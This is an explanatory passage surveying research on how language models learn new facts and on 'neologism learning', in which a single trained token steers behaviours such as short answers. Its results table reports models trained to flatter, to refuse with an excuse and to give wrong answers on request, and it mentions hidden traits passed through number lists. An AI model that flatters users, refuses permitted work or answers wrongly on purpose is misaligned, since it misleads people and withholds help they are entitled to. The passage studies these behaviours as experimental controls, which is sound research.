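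Models learn unknown facts slowly, but this can't be the whole reason. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that a small GPT-3 model learned to name invented people from their descriptions with 99.9% accuracy, yet never produced the right description when given a name. A model of the same size reversed such statements almost perfectly when they were in its prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same invented facts and found that models usually drew more inferences from the prompt. The gap was smaller when the facts formed a connected body of knowledge, perhaps because the fine-tuned model could also infer the answer from related facts.

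A model trained on a sentence can learn to reproduce it without working out what follows from it, but a model that reads the sentence in a prompt can apply reasoning skills it already has. Park and colleagues therefore had the model read each news item, write questions about it and answer them, then trained it on the questions and answers without the item. This nearly closed the gap between training and prompting in mathematics and coding for the larger models, while training on paraphrases of the news hardly helped. Lampinen and colleagues also got much better results by adding the model's own inferences to the training data.

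The order of the training text also matters. When Park and colleagues put the news item before each question and answer, the model learned almost nothing that it could use later without the item. They suggest that the item made the answers easy to predict, so the prediction gap in Ren's formula was almost zero and training had little to change.

The same effect might explain why the personhood model relied on cues. If a document reports the consortium's findings and then discusses what they mean for companies, the model can predict the discussion from the findings. It would learn little about reaching the same conclusions when nobody mentions the report. The researcher suggests removing the institutions from the documents, which would partly test this. A fuller test would also remove the date and the term "long-horizon" from some documents, and include some that discuss the treatment of AI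 systems without first stating the finding.

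## Teaching a new concept through a new word

Training Qwen3-32B on documents about moral personhood changed weights that the model also uses for other subjects. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and language models categorize the world differently, so each needs new words for the other's concepts. They propose neologism learning, which adds one new word to a model's vocabulary and trains only that word, leaving all the old weights unchanged.

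### One trainable vector

A language model looks up a stored vector for each token in its prompt and computes everything else from those vectors. Neologism learning adds a token, such as "~short", whose vector usually starts as a copy of an ordinary word's vector. Each training prompt consists of a question and the sentence "Give me a ~short answer." It is paired with a better answer, which is short, and a worse one, which resembles the model's usual answers. Gradient descent then adjusts only the new vector.

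The loss has the same form as DPO's, with one more term:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO's loss can fall just because the worse answer becomes less probable. This term falls only if the better answer gains probability.

The model's behaviour can't change on prompts without the word, because the new vector enters the calculation only when the word is present. In Ren's formula, the similarity $\mathcal{K}$ between a training prompt and any such prompt is exactly zero, since no trainable number affects the model's answers to both. By comparison, even the random identifiers that caused little forgetting overlapped somewhat with real cities.

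The small network that predicts whether a bird flies shows the difference. If $w_{\text{bird}}$ stays frozen at 1 and only $w_{\text{penguin}}$ can change, training lowers $w_{\text{penguin}}$ to −1. The network then gets the penguin right and still predicts 1 for the robin and the wren.

### Seven behaviours and their combinations

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, seven behaviours, each through a new word. They trained each word on 2,100 examples based on 700 questions and tested it on 100 other questions. They also stopped the model from writing the new words, which would otherwise have taken a little probability from the old ones, even in answers to ordinary prompts.

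| Behaviour | Without the word | Training answers | With the word | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers (words) | 778 | 1,512 | 1,046 | 36% |
| Short answers (words) | 787 | 90 | 54 | 105% |
| Single-sentence answers (sentences) | 42.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 98% |
| Frequent use of "like" (share of words) | 0.3% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 103% |
| Flattery (score out of 10) | 1.6 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 103% |
| Refusal with an excuse (score out of 10) | 1.3 | 9.1 | 8.7 | 95% |
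| Wrong answers (score out of 10) | 1.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 103% |

The last column is

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score with the word} - \text{score without it}}{\text{score of training answers} - \text{score without the word}}$$

A result above 100% means the model went further than its training answers. Sherif and Hovland's work suggested that a model might exaggerate an unfamiliar norm, but only the short answers show much exaggeration.

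For the last five behaviours in the table, ten worked examples in the prompt, without training, closed 46% of the gap on average, compared with about 100% for the trained words. Hewitt and colleagues also taught words for five narrower subjects, such as islands. One training answer about getting promoted describes feeling "surrounded by water with no way to get to the promotion mainland". For four of the five subjects, the word worked about as well as a written description of the subject.

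Combining new words was harder. After training with the single sentence "Give me a ~concept answer", prompts that contained two new words closed only 52% of the gap. Training on more varied phrasings, some of them negated, for about ten times as many steps raised this to 76%. Adding a penalty to stop the vectors growing unusually long improved the results for single words but lowered the figure for two words to 54%.

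In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained Gemma on three new words together. One meant short answers, one meant answers with many numbers, and one meant answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, assigns a higher probability than to Gemma's usual ones. The third concept has no obvious English name. With its word alone in the prompt, 67% of answers met the goal, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. With all three words in the prompt, 39% of answers were short, 47% had many numbers and 67% were more probable under Gemini. The training data included such combinations, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can combine words in ways it has not seen.

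Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, first trained a token for each behaviour, such as answering in Spanish or in 10 to 50 words. They then froze those tokens and trained another to mean "and". They trained it only on pairs of behaviours, but it also worked with behaviours that were not in those pairs and with three behaviours at once. On new combinations, the tokens did better than merging a separate LoRA adapter for each behaviour.

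### A word against an adapter

In December 2025, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared teaching a model a new word with fine-tuning it, in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. They taught Mistral 7B Instruct the words "~short", for answers under 50 words, and "~kidmode", for answers that suit a young child. For each behaviour, they also trained a rank-8 LoRA adapter on the same 1,030 questions and answers, without the new word in the prompt. GPT-4o mini scored the answers meant for children.

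| | Short answers (average words) | Answers for children (score out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 303.1 | 3.0 |
| New word | 53.0 | 6.1 |
| LoRA adapter | 346.3 | 5.7 |
| Plain English instruction | 54.7 | 6.9 |
| Both new words together | 81.7 | 4.1 |
| Training answers | 41.2 | 7.5 |

The words closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap, while the first adapter widened it by 16.5% and the second closed 60.3% of it. Each word has 4,096 trainable numbers and each adapter has 3,407,872, about 830 times as many. A pass through the data took 50 to 54 minutes for a word and 80 to 89 for an adapter.

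The adapter's average length is misleading because the model sometimes repeated the same sentences until it reached the limit of 2,000 tokens. The adapter's median answer had 75.5 words, which closes 86.9% of the gap. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry used the same learning rate for both methods and did not search for the best settings for LoRA. They also list ten passes through the data for "~kidmode" but only five for its adapter. These results suggest that one vector can do about as well as a much larger adapter on simple matters of style. A plain English instruction also did about as well, and it did better for the children's answers.

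Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026), in *Skill Neologisms*, trained a small model to rearrange digits, then taught it further operations, such as shifting every digit one place to the right. With either LoRA or new tokens, the model learned to combine these almost perfectly with operations from the training data. When the test combined them with an operation left out of that data, LoRA did worst and only the new tokens worked consistently.

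*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared learned tokens with LoRA on finding objects in specialised images, using ten labelled pictures per subject. One to three learned tokens matched the accuracy of the best LoRA adapter. That adapter lowered the model's accuracy on general questions about images by 35%, while the tokens didn't lower it because they left the model's weights unchanged. A developer can also restore the original model by unloading the adapter, so the advantage of a word is mostly practical. A user can use the word for one question or one part of a request and leave it out of the next.

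### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues then asked Gemma to explain its new words, a method they call self-verbalisation. None of the training examples described a word's meaning, but when asked about the word used to request wrong answers, Gemma said that the requested answers have "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A model's explanation of a new word can look wrong but still work. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, its response described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and listed "lack" as a synonym. They then added "Give me a lack answer" after ordinary questions, and Gemma's average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers also became much shorter. Hewitt and colleagues call words like "lack" machine-only synonyms.

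The researchers' general test, called plug-in evaluation, replaces the new word with the model's own description of it and measures the behaviour again. For longer descriptions, they asked Gemma twelve questions about each word and had Gemini summarise the replies as an instruction. These instructions closed 83% of the gap on average, compared with 92% for the words themselves and 39% for the best single synonyms.

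The 83% is probably too high a measure of how well Gemma can describe what it learned. Each of the twelve questions also asked for an answer in the new style, so Gemini could describe the style it saw instead of the one Gemma reported. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". A description can also pass the test by producing something other than what Gemma was trained on. For the wrong-answer word, an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters closed 127% of the gap, although the training data called for incorrect answers rather than gibberish.

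A new word also seems to keep some of the meaning of the ordinary word that supplied its starting vector. The word for frequent "like" started from "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The flattery word also started from "single", and its synonyms included "unmatched", "unrivaled" and "unique", which combine praise with the idea of being the only one. This looks like a small case of assimilation, in which the old meaning affects the new one, although the flattery word worked well.

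In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that a model can sometimes describe a learned pattern that people can't see in the data. They used lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love a certain animal. They trained 128 vectors on each dataset, asked the model to put them into words, and kept the wording that best predicted the numbers. In 18 of 20 runs, the chosen wording named the right animal. Without that selection, the model often gave a generic answer such as "You are a helpful assistant". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a summary of the work on neologisms, states that nobody yet knows when self-verbalisation works.

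### A new concept or a pointer to old ones

Because the weights are frozen, a new word can only trigger abilities the model already has. Most of the behaviours in these experiments can be described in plain English, and the researchers created the training answers by giving a model that description. "~short" is therefore more like a new name for brevity than a new concept. Berthon and colleagues note that learned tokens can succeed only if the new task is not too different from what the model was trained on in pretraining.

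A word that points to a mixture of old concepts can still be useful. Asking Gemma in English for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the same clipped tone as the trained word, so the word refers to something more specific than its nearest English description. The word for answers that Gemini finds probable seems to work partly by making answers short, since 63% of the answers it produced were also short. A mixture functions much like a concept if a model can reuse, negate and combine it, and "~kidmode" passed some of these tests. Asking for a "not ~kidmode" answer made the model more technical, and "anti-~kidmode" made it more technical still.

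But a word may produce a behaviour without the model recognising that behaviour by name. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for unwanted traits in two small Qwen models, then used the words to ask which of two answers showed more of the trait. Words trained only through requests like "Give me a ~concept answer" failed 11 of 12 tests, while words trained on questions about naming, recognising and comparing the trait nearly always passed.

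Larger models could use words trained this second way to recognise reckless sports advice almost perfectly, but they described the words poorly. Qwen most often defined its word as "imbalance", with a few answers such as "risky" and "careless". Gemma's answers included "understand" and "lied", while OLMo's were "entity" or "object", much like its answers for an untrained copy of "thing". Using the word alone as a system prompt made reckless answers only slightly more likely in Qwen and no more likely in Gemma. Producing a behaviour, recognising it and describing it are therefore partly separate abilities.

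In schema terms, learning a new word is closest to the kind of accommodation that forms a new schema without revising an old one. There is better evidence that the model learns a reusable combination of old concepts than that it learns a wholly new concept. A stronger test would teach the model a word for a distinction it can't already make, then check whether it can recognise new cases as well as produce them.

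### How much one vector can hold

A single vector was enough for most of the simple styles, but the word for long answers closed only 36% of its gap. In Berthon and colleagues' digit tasks, the model needed about five vectors per skill to perform almost perfectly in familiar combinations. Performance in new combinations improved up to about 20 vectors and then declined, apparently because the larger sets overfitted the training combinations. None of these experiments involved storing thousands of separate facts, such as which counties small towns are in.

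Models also sometimes make up other new words. When Park, Ramamurthi and Terry asked Mistral to describe "~kidmode" answers, it produced "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily", and defined "Poornessily" as making things simple and easy to understand. They had not prevented the model from writing "~kidmode" itself, and they suspect that these words were failed attempts at it by a model that had seen too few examples of the word in answers. The invented words are probably errors, not names for other concepts.

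### A value that depends on a word

The method guarantees that the model's behaviour is unchanged when the new word is absent. This is its main protection, but also its main weakness for teaching a value meant to apply everywhere. A model taught "~honest" would be no more honest than before when the word was missing. A developer could put the word in every system prompt, but then every answer would depend on the new vector, and the guarantee would no longer apply to any of them.

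Over-extension could also return. Ibrahim and colleagues found that asking for warmth in a system prompt made models somewhat more likely to accept false claims. A learned "~warm" might do the same, because the association between warmth and agreement would still be in the frozen weights. Training only a new word can't correct that association or any other mistaken concept the model already has.

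The method is better suited to norms that apply only in some situations. A word for taarof could help a model answer the Iranian taxi driver without changing how it replies to one in Toronto. But somebody would have to recognise the situation and add the word to the prompt, since the model in Hewitt and colleagues' experiments couldn't write the new words itself.

To make a value apply without the word, a developer could use the word to generate answers and then train the model to give the same answers when the word is absent. This method, called context distillation, would change the shared weights, so it could again cause interference and over-extension. The developer could first compare the model's answers with and without the word to find out what else the word changes. At that stage, removing the word is still enough to undo the lesson.
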